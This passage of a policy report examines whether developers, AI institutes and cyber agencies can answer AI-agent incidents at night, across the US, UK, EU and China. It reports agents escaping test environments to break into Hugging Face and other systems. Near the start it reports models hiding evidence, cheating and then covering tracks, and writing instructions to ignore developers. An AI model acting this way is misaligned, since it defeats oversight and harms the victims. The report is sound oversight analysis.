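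Monitoring could also become less reliable as agents learn to hide what they do. Rein notes that recent incidents left plenty of evidence in logs and in the models' written reasoning. Current models still seem bad at concealment, but some have tried it. AISI reported that an agent in its test edited its earlier activity to look harmless after someone publicly challenged code it had submitted. According to Fried and Sabin, the cases OpenAI disclosed in September included models that left instructions for their future selves to cover their tracks after cheating. An unreleased model also wrote directions to ignore developer messages into summaries of its own work.

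Rein therefore wants developers to protect the systems that record and display an agent's activity as strictly as any other security-critical system. This matters even more at night, when the person on call may have to decide within half an hour using only those records.

### AI institutes

AISI responded very quickly on 28 July, but the alert came on a Tuesday morning, when the team running the test was at work. Staff were also able to act on what they found. They ended the runs and disabled internal access to AISI's most capable models. This does not show how AISI would have responded to an alert at 3 a.m. on the Sunday, when the agents may already have been out of bounds for a day.

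A duty officer that weekend might have had nothing to respond to, because AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test as it ran. AISI is now introducing monitoring that can flag or block an action as it happens. Blocking doesn't require anyone to be on duty, but someone has to receive a flag, and AISI doesn't say in its account of the incident who that would be at a weekend.

That account gives no emergency contact either. There is no public evidence that AISI, its American counterpart CAISI or any other AI institute has a night duty officer or an emergency line. This fits the mandates of AISI and CAISI, which both describe their work as testing and research and don't mention taking calls from the victims of an attack.

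AISI probably has enough staff to run an on-call rota. It had more than 100 technical staff in 2025, and six people could fill a rota by each being on call one week in six. That would be a heavy burden for an institute with 20 or 30 specialists, especially if only a few of them knew the model in question. The person on call could help to interpret the behaviour of a model that a developer hosts, but couldn't halt the model.

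### National cyber agencies

Unlike the AI institutes, national cyber agencies advertise ways to reach them at any hour. In its 2025 advisories, CISA told victims to contact its 24/7 Operations Center by email or by phone on 1-844-SAY-CISA. Australia's national cyber agency has a 24-hour hotline, 1300 CYBER1. In France, callers can reach the national response team, CERT-FR, day and night by dialling 3218.

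In Britain, the police have run the after-hours telephone line. Organisations under live attack could ring Action Fraud, the national reporting service for fraud and cyber crime, at any hour; it became Report Fraud in December 2025. The NCSC takes incident reports through an online form. It also runs Early Warning, a free service that notifies organisations of possible threats to their networks, and AISI recommends it to organisations of all kinds. If a small company has registered an inbox that nobody checks at weekends, a warning sent on Saturday night will go unread until Monday.

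A hotline lets a caller get through, but in an AI incident the caller also needs someone who can recognise an AI agent's behaviour and guess which developer to contact. It is not publicly clear whether CISA, NCSC, the Australian agency or CERT-FR has AI specialists on its night rota. A duty officer without AI expertise could still take the report, warn other likely victims, and bring in a specialist if one were on call.

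CISA has fewer people to call in than it used to. By mid-2025, about 1,000 employees, roughly a third of the workforce, had left or been removed from active service. One employee told Cybersecurity Dive that this left around 2,200, not counting contractors, many of whom had also stopped working there.

A year later the number had hardly changed. Daily Security Review's *CISA Faces $700M More Cuts as Mullin Signals Restructure* puts CISA's workforce in June 2026 at about 2,200, against an authorised strength of 3,400. On 3 June, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin told a House committee that the target was about 2,800. That is about 600 more than the agency had, although the article presents it as a further reduction. The administration had also proposed cutting the agency's 2027 budget by more than $700 million, which would make the target harder to reach.

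CISA's acting director announced plans in March to hire more than 300 people, according to an August 2026 letter about the cuts from Rep. Walkinshaw's office (2026). If 300 arrived and nobody else left, the agency would have about 2,500 people. *One Year After DOGE Cuts, Cybersecurity Agency Struggles Over Staffing* (Bhakta, 2026) reports that lawmakers and former officials doubt the agency can fully carry out its mission in its current state.

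It is unclear how many of those who left worked in the operations centre. Staffing two seats around the clock takes about eleven people, so an agency of 2,200 can keep its phones answered if it chooses to. The departures are more likely to make it harder for the duty officer to find an analyst who can take on an unfamiliar case on a Sunday.

In the table, "nothing found" means there is no public evidence that the organisation covers AI incidents at night. It may well have cover that it hasn't made public, so no row is marked "office hours".

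| Organisation | Cover at night and weekends | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | On-call rota | Covers several functions, which OpenAI doesn't name |
| Anthropic | Nothing found | Has an incident commander, but the hours are unclear |
| Google DeepMind, Meta | Nothing found | Must have engineers on call for their other services |
| Z.ai | 24-hour duty roster, by its own account | Could be a staffed watch or an on-call rota |
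| xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud | Nothing found | Did not return the 2026 questionnaire |
| Hugging Face | On-call rota | Severe alerts page a responder within minutes |
| AISI | Nothing found | Fast response on a weekday morning |
| CAISSI | Nothing found | Mandate centres on testing and research |
| CISA | Staffed watch | 24-hour operations centre; AI expertise at night unclear |
| NCSC | Unclear | Online form; the police have run the 24-hour line |
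| Australia's cyber agency, CERT-FR | 24-hour telephone line | AI expertise at night unclear |

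## What connects developers, institutes and cyber responders in the United States?

CISA takes calls at any hour and OpenAI has engineers on call, but a victim who calls CISA still needs a way to reach those engineers. American officials and companies have set up several arrangements that could provide one. Most of them exist to share information about threats or software flaws, work that can usually wait until morning. Hugging Face needed a faster answer in July 2026, when it didn't know whose agent had been in its servers, and it ended up publishing a blog post.

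### The Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative

CISA works with companies and foreign partners on cyber defence through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC). In January 2025 the JCDC published the AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, a guide for organisations that develop, supply or use AI.

According to CISA's announcement, a company that finds an incident or vulnerability involving an AI system decides whether to share it, since nothing in the playbook is compulsory. If it does, it sends CISA details that other defenders can act on. CISA then chooses from the responses explained in the playbook. CISA says it "may" take these actions, so a company that shares an alert at night can't count on any particular one.

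This suits a developer that already knows something is wrong with its own system. Hugging Face, by contrast, knew about the attack but not about the model. It would have had to give CISA its evidence and rely on CISA to ask every developer about it. CISA could do that, but its announcement doesn't mention such a service.

About 150 AI specialists from government, industry and other countries helped shape the playbook in two tabletop exercises hosted by Microsoft and the AI company Scale AI. Participants in a tabletop exercise talk through an invented incident, which can show whether they know whom to call, but not whether anyone would answer outside working hours. The security chief of HiddenLayer, a company that protects AI systems, said the playbook set a standard for working together "in real-time", a claim that a discussion exercise cannot establish.

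One aim of the exercises, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise*, was to assess how the participants would work together on cyber incidents "involving an AI-enabled system". That description is broad enough to cover the July attacks, since a break-in is a cyber incident whether or not anyone ordered the agent to carry it out. It fits less well when an agent misbehaves without hacking anything.

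The same page lists an email address for the JCDC's AI work and CISA's main telephone number. The 24-hour operations centre can take a first call at night, but it is unclear whether the operator could then reach anyone on the JCDC's AI team or at a developer before morning.

### The AI-ISAC

The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI information sharing and analysis center, or AI-ISAC. Existing ISACs mostly serve a single sector, such as banking or water, and this would be the first to cover a technology that all sectors use. Under the plan, the Department of Homeland Security (which contains CISA), CAISI and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director would establish the center. The plan also recommended improving the response to incidents that involve flaws in AI systems, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

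AI companies would probably use the centre to warn each other about threats and brief the government, which could then alert businesses and infrastructure operators. Cybersecurity Dive lists autonomous malware, phishing and vulnerabilities in AI models as examples of what the centre might cover. An agent that spreads through other people's networks would look a lot like autonomous malware to those networks' defenders, so the centre could be useful in a case like Hugging Face's.

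On 3 February 2026, more than six months after the plan came out, the centre was still under discussion. Nick Andersen, then the head of cybersecurity at CISA, told reporters that he knew of no timeline. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* quotes him describing a "pre-decisional memo" that was moving through government and contained a couple of options. Officials were still deciding how to balance government and industry leadership. They also wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, or building something so unsatisfactory that the industry would set up a parallel group.

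Who leads the centre would affect a round-the-clock watch. Companies might speak more freely to a centre they ran themselves, while one inside the Department of Homeland Security could sit next to CISA's operators and use their night shift. Andersen's reported remarks don't cover the centre's hours.

A private body called AI-ISAC launched in Florida in October 2025. It is separate from the government's project of the same name, and a victim searching for help in a hurry could confuse the two.

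### The June 2026 order and its clearinghouse

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, directing the Treasury to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" within 30 days. The Treasury had to consult the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA, and work with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. Because advanced models can now find software flaws far faster than people can fix them, the order gave the clearinghouse the job of coordinating the search for flaws, checking that they are real, and getting patches to the people who need them.

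The White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, one day after Hugging Face cut off the agents. Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) describes a coordination group of leading AI developers and essential services, announced the same day. The group appears to be Gold Eagle, because both stem from the same part of the June order.

Officials didn't name the developers, but Anthropic was likely to take part, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Insurance Journal includes developers of open-source AI models in the group, while the White House refers to open-source software partners.

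Reports reach Gold Eagle through VINCE, an online platform for handling software flaws. Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, along with a long-standing team of vulnerability specialists called the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC). Gold Eagle removes duplicates and checks that the flaws are real. Engineers from industry and government then rank the flaws and work on fixes. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reported that, at the launch, Gold Eagle's administrators were still building a way to tell affected organisations about a flaw without leaking it to attackers.

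In the July incident, OpenAI's agents used a flaw in Artifactory, which OpenAI reported directly to JFrog. This process would have been the right place to report that flaw, but it had no obvious place for a report that an unknown agent was inside Hugging Face. In early September, Gold Eagle still covered only software flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, advises companies to keep reporting active incidents through existing channels. For ordinary vulnerability reports, CISA similarly describes Gold Eagle as an addition to its own disclosure programme, according to ExecutiveGov.

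Gold Eagle is also supposed to keep several organisations from scanning for the same flaws, which requires some record of who is scanning what. A responder with access to that record could more quickly tell an authorised scan from an attack. But Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, points out that such coordination only works on "the people inside the tent". An agent that had escaped from its test wouldn't appear in that record.

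Neither the order nor the launch announcement gives operating hours. Software can accept reports all night, but a person has to deal with the serious ones. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that CERT/CC didn't have the money for enough analysts. Without more analysts, reports could sit for weeks or even months, which would be bad for patching and too slow to help with an attack in progress.

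At launch, the administration hadn't specified which agency would handle daily operations. By 29 July it still hadn't explained how companies could take part or what would protect the information they sent, according to K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026). The September alert from Wiley Rein describes the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as joint managers, and adds that companies' legal protection for sharing information might depend on a 2015 law that was about to expire.

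Some people defend the Treasury's leading role, since large banks were among the first companies to use Anthropic's Mythos to look for flaws. Moussouris objects that researchers and software companies have spent decades building trust with CERT/CC and CISA, and that the Treasury has no such relationships. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI coding company Corridor, would rather the government restaff CISA and rebuild its partnerships with infrastructure operators, many of which the administration had frozen. Both work in the private security industry, and Stamos's view that the private sector needs no government help here suits that industry's interests. Their point about trust still applies to incidents, because a developer asked at night to halt a model will want to recognise the person asking.

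Gold Eagle involves AI companies, infrastructure operators, CISA and the NSA, which is much of the membership that a joint round-the-clock watch would need. It has no mandate to handle incidents and, as far as its public descriptions show, no staff on duty overnight.

### Early access to models

The June order also gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary process for the government to see some models before their release. Developers could give the government a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before other trusted partners received it. The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, using classified tests of their hacking ability. Under the order, none of this may be interpreted as a licensing requirement.

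In *Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence Expands Cybersecurity, Federal Oversight*, Austin and Barsky (2026) note that developers may find it hard to tell which models will qualify, because the tests are classified. They also expect customers and policymakers to press companies to take part, even though the process is voluntary.

Early access could help in an emergency, because government analysts who had spent a month with a model might recognise its behaviour in a victim's logs or know which defences it tends to get past. But the 30 days come shortly before release, and a model can cause an incident earlier. Most of the July attack on Hugging Face came from a family of OpenAI's research models that were still in internal testing. Early access also doesn't oblige the developer to warn anyone when a test goes wrong.

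The order also directs the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers, including through AI agents. This fits cases where a criminal instructs an agent better than it fits the July attacks, which nobody had ordered.

### CAISI's agreements with developers

In August 2024, the American AI institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The agreements also covered joint research into testing and reducing risks. The institute therefore has working contacts at both companies whose agents attacked outside systems in July.

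It is unclear whether the agreements require either side to warn the other urgently. Evaluators and developers who have each other's phone numbers could call outside working hours, but the technical staff who arrange model access may not be able to halt a model.

CAISI also leads the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of government testers. It started with experts from the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, the NSA and the National Institutes of Health. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* adds that people from more than ten agencies were taking part by May 2026. A duty officer at CISA who needed someone to interpret an agent's behaviour could reasonably call one of them. But the taskforce's job is research and testing, so this would be an improvised use of it, and a rota of specialists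 on call overnight would be a new commitment.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share information about serious risks from advanced AI. The Forum first tried it among Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It wants to bring in other developers, but as of May 2026 its account of the scheme covered only those six. Hugging Face, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers were not among them.

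The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws in models, such as a jailbreak (a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) or poisoned training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them. Members can share details of the attackers, their methods and the technical traces they leave.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, including help with weapons, offensive hacking and "model autonomy".

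None of these categories neatly fits a stray agent. The threats category covers attacks on AI models, not attacks by a model on somebody else's network. A developer could still use the third category to tell the others that its model had escaped a test and hacked a real company, since that is evidence about both hacking and autonomy. Anthropic had findings like this on Friday 24 July, but it is unclear whether it shared them through the Forum.

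Even if it did, the warning would probably not have reached Britain's AISI, whose own agents went out of bounds the next day, because in May the Frontier Model Forum was still exploring how to share information with governments. Although AISI was testing the members' models, it would have needed a separate warning from one of them.

The agreement also limits members to nine uses of the information they receive, all meant to make frontier AI safer or more secure. These include testing models, improving safeguards and detecting threats. The list also includes incident response, but in the sense of preparing plans and countermeasures in advance. A member that received a live alert could probably search its own servers for the same activity as a form of threat detection. It is less clear that the member could pass the alert to CISA overnight without first getting legal advice.

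These limits are meant to make companies more willing to tell competitors about weaknesses by preventing the competitors from exploiting the information commercially. The Forum also designed the scheme to protect intellectual property and comply with antitrust law. The Forum reports that sharing led to concrete improvements in safety and security at member firms in the first year. Its brief doesn't include operating hours or response times, so outsiders can't judge how quickly a warning would pass between members over a weekend.

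### The accord and task force of autumn 2026

After the July incidents, the White House took up AI safety more directly with the companies. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord containing voluntary commitments on 29 September. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta also take part in the Forum's agreement, as does Google through its subsidiary Google DeepMind.

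Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a four-point plan built around independent audits and strong internal controls. Better controls might have caught the July agents sooner. But audits happen on a schedule and don't give victims a contact to call.

Five days later, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure operators and civil society groups. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission would lead it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026), but *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) reports that it would have four leaders and that Trump hadn't said what powers it would have.

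The White House AI task force did not include CISA. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported this the day after the announcement, and the agency was still absent four weeks later. *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) cited experts who warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. The omission seems odd for an incident at night, because CISA leads the federal effort to help victims and has the desk that takes their calls. The task force might still be useful once a case needs a senior decision, provided CISA's duty officer knows how to reach it.

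### If Hugging Face had called at 3 a.m.

The arrangements can be tested together against the seven functions of a watch by imagining that Hugging Face had caught the intruder in the early hours of Sunday 12 July 2026, with everything that exists now already in place.

| Function | Closest thing available | What is missing or unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Known contact | CISA's telephone number; the JCDC's AI email address | An emergency number for each developer |
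| Intake at any hour | CISA's operations centre | Whether the operator could reach an AI specialist |
| Triage | CISA's analysts and CAISI's testers, separately | Someone to combine their judgments; a common severity scale |
| Authority to act | Each developer, over the models it hosts | A trigger agreed between organisations |
| Secure channels | The Forum's, for six companies; VINCE, for software flaws | A channel that includes the victim, the developers and government |
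| Escalation | Possibly the Super Intelligence Force | Its powers, and its link to CISA |
| Practice | The JCDC's two tabletop exercises | A live test of a call at night |

The call itself would have gone well. An operator at CISA would have taken the report, and the agency could have started warning other likely targets. An AI-ISAC might have helped spread the warning if the government had opened one by then.

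The next step would have been to find the developer, but no public evidence shows that any organisation has this job. The operator would have needed to send the agents' traces to every major developer and ask each to check its logs. The Forum can reach six of them, but Hugging Face isn't a member, and the Forum's arrangements for sharing with government were still unsettled in May. CAISI had contacts at some developers, but nothing public requires its staff to pass on a victim's question at night. OpenAI's agents were on its own research network, so a quick search there might have produced an answer that weekend, eight days before the companies made the connection.

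If OpenAI had found the match, someone would have had to decide whether the agents were attacking Hugging Face or doing what their test required, a judgment OpenAI's responders had already got wrong in June. A CISA analyst understands intrusions, a CAISI tester understands models, and OpenAI's researchers knew the test. No publicly described arrangement puts these people on the same call or specifies whose judgment prevails if they disagree.

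Only OpenAI could then have halted its agents, and none of these arrangements is known to oblige a developer to do so within a set time. Reporting laws in California and other states require notice but not a shutdown. The federal government has some leverage. In June 2026 it forced Anthropic to take its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos models offline over security worries, and relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record. Such an order comes from senior officials who have had time to discuss it. A duty officer at 3 a.m. could only ask OpenAI to stop, unless the government and the company had agreed beforehand what evidence would oblige it to do so.

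## What links exist in Britain, in the EU and between governments?

In AISI's July incident, models built by two Californian companies attacked outside systems from machines run by the British government. Responding to such an incident may require people in more than one country. Britain, the EU and China each have an established way to handle a large cyberattack, but they have involved AI developers in it to different degrees. The links between governments are newer and mostly untested.

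### Britain

AISI belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), while NCSC is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and leads the technical response to serious cyberattacks anywhere in the country. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre looks after the government's own systems. The *Government Cyber Security Strategy* (2022) announced it as a way for departments to share threat information and respond together. NCSC is one of the partners behind the centre, so the two cyber bodies are closely tied. AISI's connection to them has more to do with research. When the government gave the institute its present name in February 2025, it said AISI would build on NCSC's expertise.

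It is fairly clear who leads the response to a cyberattack. NCSC and the police sort attacks into six categories, from a localised incident to a national cyber emergency. In the top category, ministers take charge through COBR, the government's crisis committee, and NCSC coordinates the work across departments. The category depends on the harm, so an attack that shut down hospitals would trigger the same response whether an AI agent or a criminal gang carried it out.

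It is harder to say who would lead if an agent did serious damage without breaking into anything, for example by moving money with permissions its owner had given it. The British government generally gives each kind of emergency a lead department. DSIT would be the natural choice because it handles AI policy and contains AISI, but it is not publicly clear whether the department has that role.

A developer's best route into this structure is probably AISI, which tests the leading companies' models before release. The government also signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, so people on both sides know each other. The memoranda are voluntary and deal mainly with research and the use of AI in public services. If an Anthropic engineer found on a Saturday that Claude had entered a British company's network, they could write to a contact at AISI, fill in NCSC's online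 form, or try to find the victim directly, but none of these is certain to reach anyone outside working hours.

The same problem exists in the other direction. An NCSC duty officer who suspected an American model was involved would want to ring its developer, and AISI staff are the people most likely to have the number. A short list of AISI researchers' home numbers would solve much of this problem. The two bodies may have exchanged one privately.

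### The European Union

The EU's main cybersecurity law, the NIS2 Directive (2022), provides for two networks. The CSIRTs Network connects the national technical teams (CSIRTs) and CERT-EU, the team that protects the EU's own institutions. Its members exchange details of attacks, and a member with an incident on its territory can ask the others for a coordinated response. EU-CyCLONe, the European cyber crisis liaison organisation network, connects the officials who manage crises. They build a shared picture of a large incident, assess its consequences and prepare decisions for ministers. The two networks must agree procedures for working together.

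NIS2 defines a large-scale incident as one that causes more disruption than one member state can handle or has a significant impact on at least two. The attack on Hugging Face probably did not meet this definition. An agent that spread through companies in several countries could cause a large-scale incident within hours. But each national CSIRT would at first see only the victims in its own country, so the CSIRTs would have to share information before anyone knew that the incident was large-scale.

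The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, and developers of the most powerful ones must report serious incidents to it. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) compares the EU's voluntary code of practice for these developers with Chinese rules, and gives the code's shortest reporting deadline as two days. The code also asks developers to estimate when their models will pass the highest risk tier reached so far, which gives the authorities some time to plan. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to restrict a model's availability in the EU. No CSIRT can do that, but the Commission must follow a formal procedure, so the power would be slow to use against an agent that is already active.

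NIS2 is older than the AI Office and gives it no role. The Commission takes part in both cyber networks, so its officials could pass a warning between them and the AI Office. There is no public evidence of a procedure that requires them to, or of anyone at the AI Office who would receive the warning at the weekend. A national CSIRT that wanted to ask every developer about an unknown agent would be in much the same position as CISA.

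### China

China's written policy goes further because it treats AI incidents as another kind of emergency, to be handled by the system the country already uses for natural disasters and epidemics. As Zhang and colleagues describe it, China's Emergency Response Law divides the work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and rebuilding. In February 2025, a new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" among the areas that need monitoring and prevention, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Two months later, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the country should establish systems for early warning and emergency response to AI risks.

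In September 2025 TC260, China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, issued detailed emergency response guidelines for companies that provide generative AI services, built on the same four phases. Companies are to prepare for emergencies, monitor their models' inputs and outputs (preferably with automated, real-time tools), act quickly once they identify an emergency, and then assess their response. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, which gives Chinese companies a common scale that American companies still lack.

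China's national cyber response team, CNCERT, has been involved in AI policy from early on. It published the country's AI Safety Governance Framework jointly with TC260, and the 2025 update added preventing loss of control as a principle. Cyber responders are less closely connected to AI policy in Washington, where the White House set up its AI task force without CISA.

Zhang and colleagues are cautious about how much all this would help in a catastrophe. They find that China's existing rules mostly deal with harmful content and ordinary security problems. For instance, the check that a public-facing model must pass before release covers discrimination, reliability and whether the model upholds "core socialist values". The TC260 guidelines are voluntary, and so is a promise by seventeen leading Chinese AI companies to deal with vulnerabilities and other risks in a timely way.

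The paper proposes that regulators require developers to test for dangerous capabilities and commit in advance to safeguards at each threshold. These measures belong to the first two phases, and the paper compares them to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes. A round-the-clock watch would operate in the third phase, about which much less is public. Z.ai says it has a 24-hour protocol for contacting government agencies, which fits the guidelines, but it is unclear who answers or whether that person could order a developer to halt a model overnight.

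### How 24 countries compare

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (November 2026) gives some idea of how common such arrangements are. The study, led by Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh for the World Internet Conference, examined 24 countries, including Britain, China, France, Germany and the United States. The researchers looked for public evidence on 130 points, such as whether an emergency plan covers AI, and combined these into 22 indicators. They gave each country a tier from S (the highest) to D on every indicator, and counted tiers S and A as "relatively stable arrangements".

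Five of the indicators bear on a watch. The middle column gives the usual way to reach tier A.

| Indicator | What tier A requires | Countries in tier S or A |
|---|---|---|
| Risk monitoring | An official body with the duty, a risk report, and either regular publication or warnings | About two-thirds |
| Coordination between agencies | A lead body, a regulator with legal powers over AI, and published work from either | More than half |
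| Emergency response | A plan that covers AI; coordination, a review or a recorded recovery; and an exercise or a real response since 2024 | Around 40% |
| Cross-border warnings and exercises | A multinational exercise with an AI scenario, plus a sharing agreement or a joint notice | Fewer than 30% |
| Incident reporting | An official channel, a legal duty to report, and a record of a real incident received or handled | Around a quarter |

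About sixteen countries watch for AI risks in some organised way, but only about ten have a tested plan for what to do next, and at most seven have practised with other countries. High-income countries did better overall. The study gives no total scores or ranking, and it warns against reading the results as a judgment on any one country's ability to govern AI.

Even tier A is a low bar for a round-the-clock watch. A country could reach it on emergency response with a written plan, a coordination rule and either a real incident it had handled or one exercise in the past two and a half years, and still have nobody on duty at a weekend. The criteria don't cover hours or response times. The high figure for coordination between agencies is easy to misread, because that indicator measures whether ministries meet, issue guidance and make rules together. Coordination in an emergency comes under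 the emergency response indicator, where a published review can take its place.

Qiao and colleagues relied on public documents up to 31 August 2026, and they acknowledge that an arrangement may exist even where they found no evidence of it. Governments tend to keep emergency contact lists private, so the real position may be somewhat better than the table suggests. Several Chinese companies that such rules would cover, including Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and Huawei, contributed to the project. But the researchers published the conditions for every tier, which makes it harder to bias the results.

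### The channel between Washington and Beijing

For several days in July, Hugging Face could not say whether its attacker ran on a Chinese model. If it had asked the American government to find out, officials would have had no dedicated channel for asking Beijing. According to *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (Xiao, 2026), the last official AI dialogue between the two countries was in May 2024. President Trump and President Xi agreed to start a new one when they met in Beijing in May 2026.

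US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed the incident channel to Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng during talks in New York on Sunday 20 September. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026), published the next day, reports that under the proposal each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. The Americans kept export controls on AI chips out of the talks, and Beijing did not initially say whether it accepted the proposal.

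The American and Chinese governments announced "a bilateral communication channel" in nearly identical statements, both quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The channel is for "SI incidents" in the American text and "AI incidents" in the Chinese one. The two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A military incident that involved AI might therefore go through either route.

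The American proposal covered only national security events, but the September statements dropped that limit without replacing it. Bessent has since described the channel as a way for either government to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its own models. As of 17 November, public materials did not define a reportable incident, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

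The main open question is who decides that an incident is serious, according to *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网). It reports that China objects to one side setting the definition alone. It also retells a CNN story from 18 September that shows why the threshold is hard to set. During the conflict with Iran in the spring, an American military analyst used a chatbot to assess a Chinese cargo ship, and the resulting report wrongly stated that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst rejected the report. The Pentagon declined to comment to CNN.

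If the story is right, an AI system's error nearly led American forces to board a Chinese ship, which is a clear near-miss. But the United States would have had to reveal an embarrassing secret to report it. The commentary suggests that the story prompted the agreement, but its only evidence is that the dates are close, and neither government has linked the two.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has spoken for the American side throughout. 虎嗅网 found in late September that no Chinese body had publicly taken on that role, and EconoTimes found nothing in November about who would staff the channel. The US Treasury doesn't run a desk for victims of cyberattacks, so it would have to pass an alert from Beijing to CISA or a developer before anyone could act on it.

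Neither government has published response times, and there is no public agreement on what the side that receives an alert should do. In a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns that without a common understanding of how to respond, one government could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

**Use.** There is no public evidence that either government has sent an alert through the channel, or that the two have tested it.

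The November talks do not seem to have settled much of this. Beforehand, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use the dialogue in Shenzhen to share testing methods and create the alert channel, which suggests that the channel was not yet working. Trump and Xi met there on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump gave no details of them.

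Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, argues that the channel should be judged as a confidence-building measure rather than as arms control, since it has no means of enforcement or verification. The United States and the Soviet Union used similar voluntary arrangements in the Cold War to make accidental escalation less likely. That standard seems fair, if modest, because a call that establishes that an attack was an accident could be very valuable even if it doesn't stop the agent.

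Stopping the agent would take more. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* argues that agreement between leaders yields only "a channel rather than a process" unless agencies on each side can evaluate models, define thresholds and authorise action. In the Hugging Face case, Beijing would have needed to ask every Chinese developer to search its logs, and Washington would have needed some reason to believe the answer. Bessent's description also covers only a government that reports on its own country's models. It is unclear whether a victim's government could use the channel to ask if a model came from the other country.

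### The Paris Call and the network of institutes

Most cross-border incidents will probably involve countries on good terms. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI has disclosed one such incident. In June 2026, during internal training and evaluation, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that individual records had been accessed. Australia has a 24-hour cyber hotline that OpenAI could have rung directly, so handling a case like this depends more on the company noticing the incident and knowing it should call than on a diplomatic channel.

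Six countries, including France and Canada, have signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, launched on 9 November 2026. So have ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The text sets no common limits on risk and no deadlines, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), so a company could send an alert a month after an incident and still keep its promise.

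OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Call, which matters because both companies' agents broke into outside systems in 2026. But the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. An alert under the Call would therefore have no agreed path to CISA, and Google's and Meta's participation in early warnings still depends on the Frontier Model Forum's separate agreement.

AI safety institutes have had their own network since 2024, first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members have run joint tests, including one on AI agents in July 2025, and in February 2026 they published points of agreement on how to run automated evaluations. Evaluators in several countries therefore know each other and have compared methods, which would help if one needed to ask whether others had seen a model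 behave in a certain way. An institute that found a model escaping from its test environment could voluntarily alert the others, but there is no public evidence that the network has an emergency contact list or that members have a duty to warn each other.

China has promoted a separate body, the World AI Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found it. Qiao and colleagues note that the chair's statement from the conference held at the same time called for early warning, emergency response and international mechanisms for managing crises. They go a little further and suggest specialist contact points in each country, with agreed criteria for escalation.

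### The cryptographic results of November and December 2026

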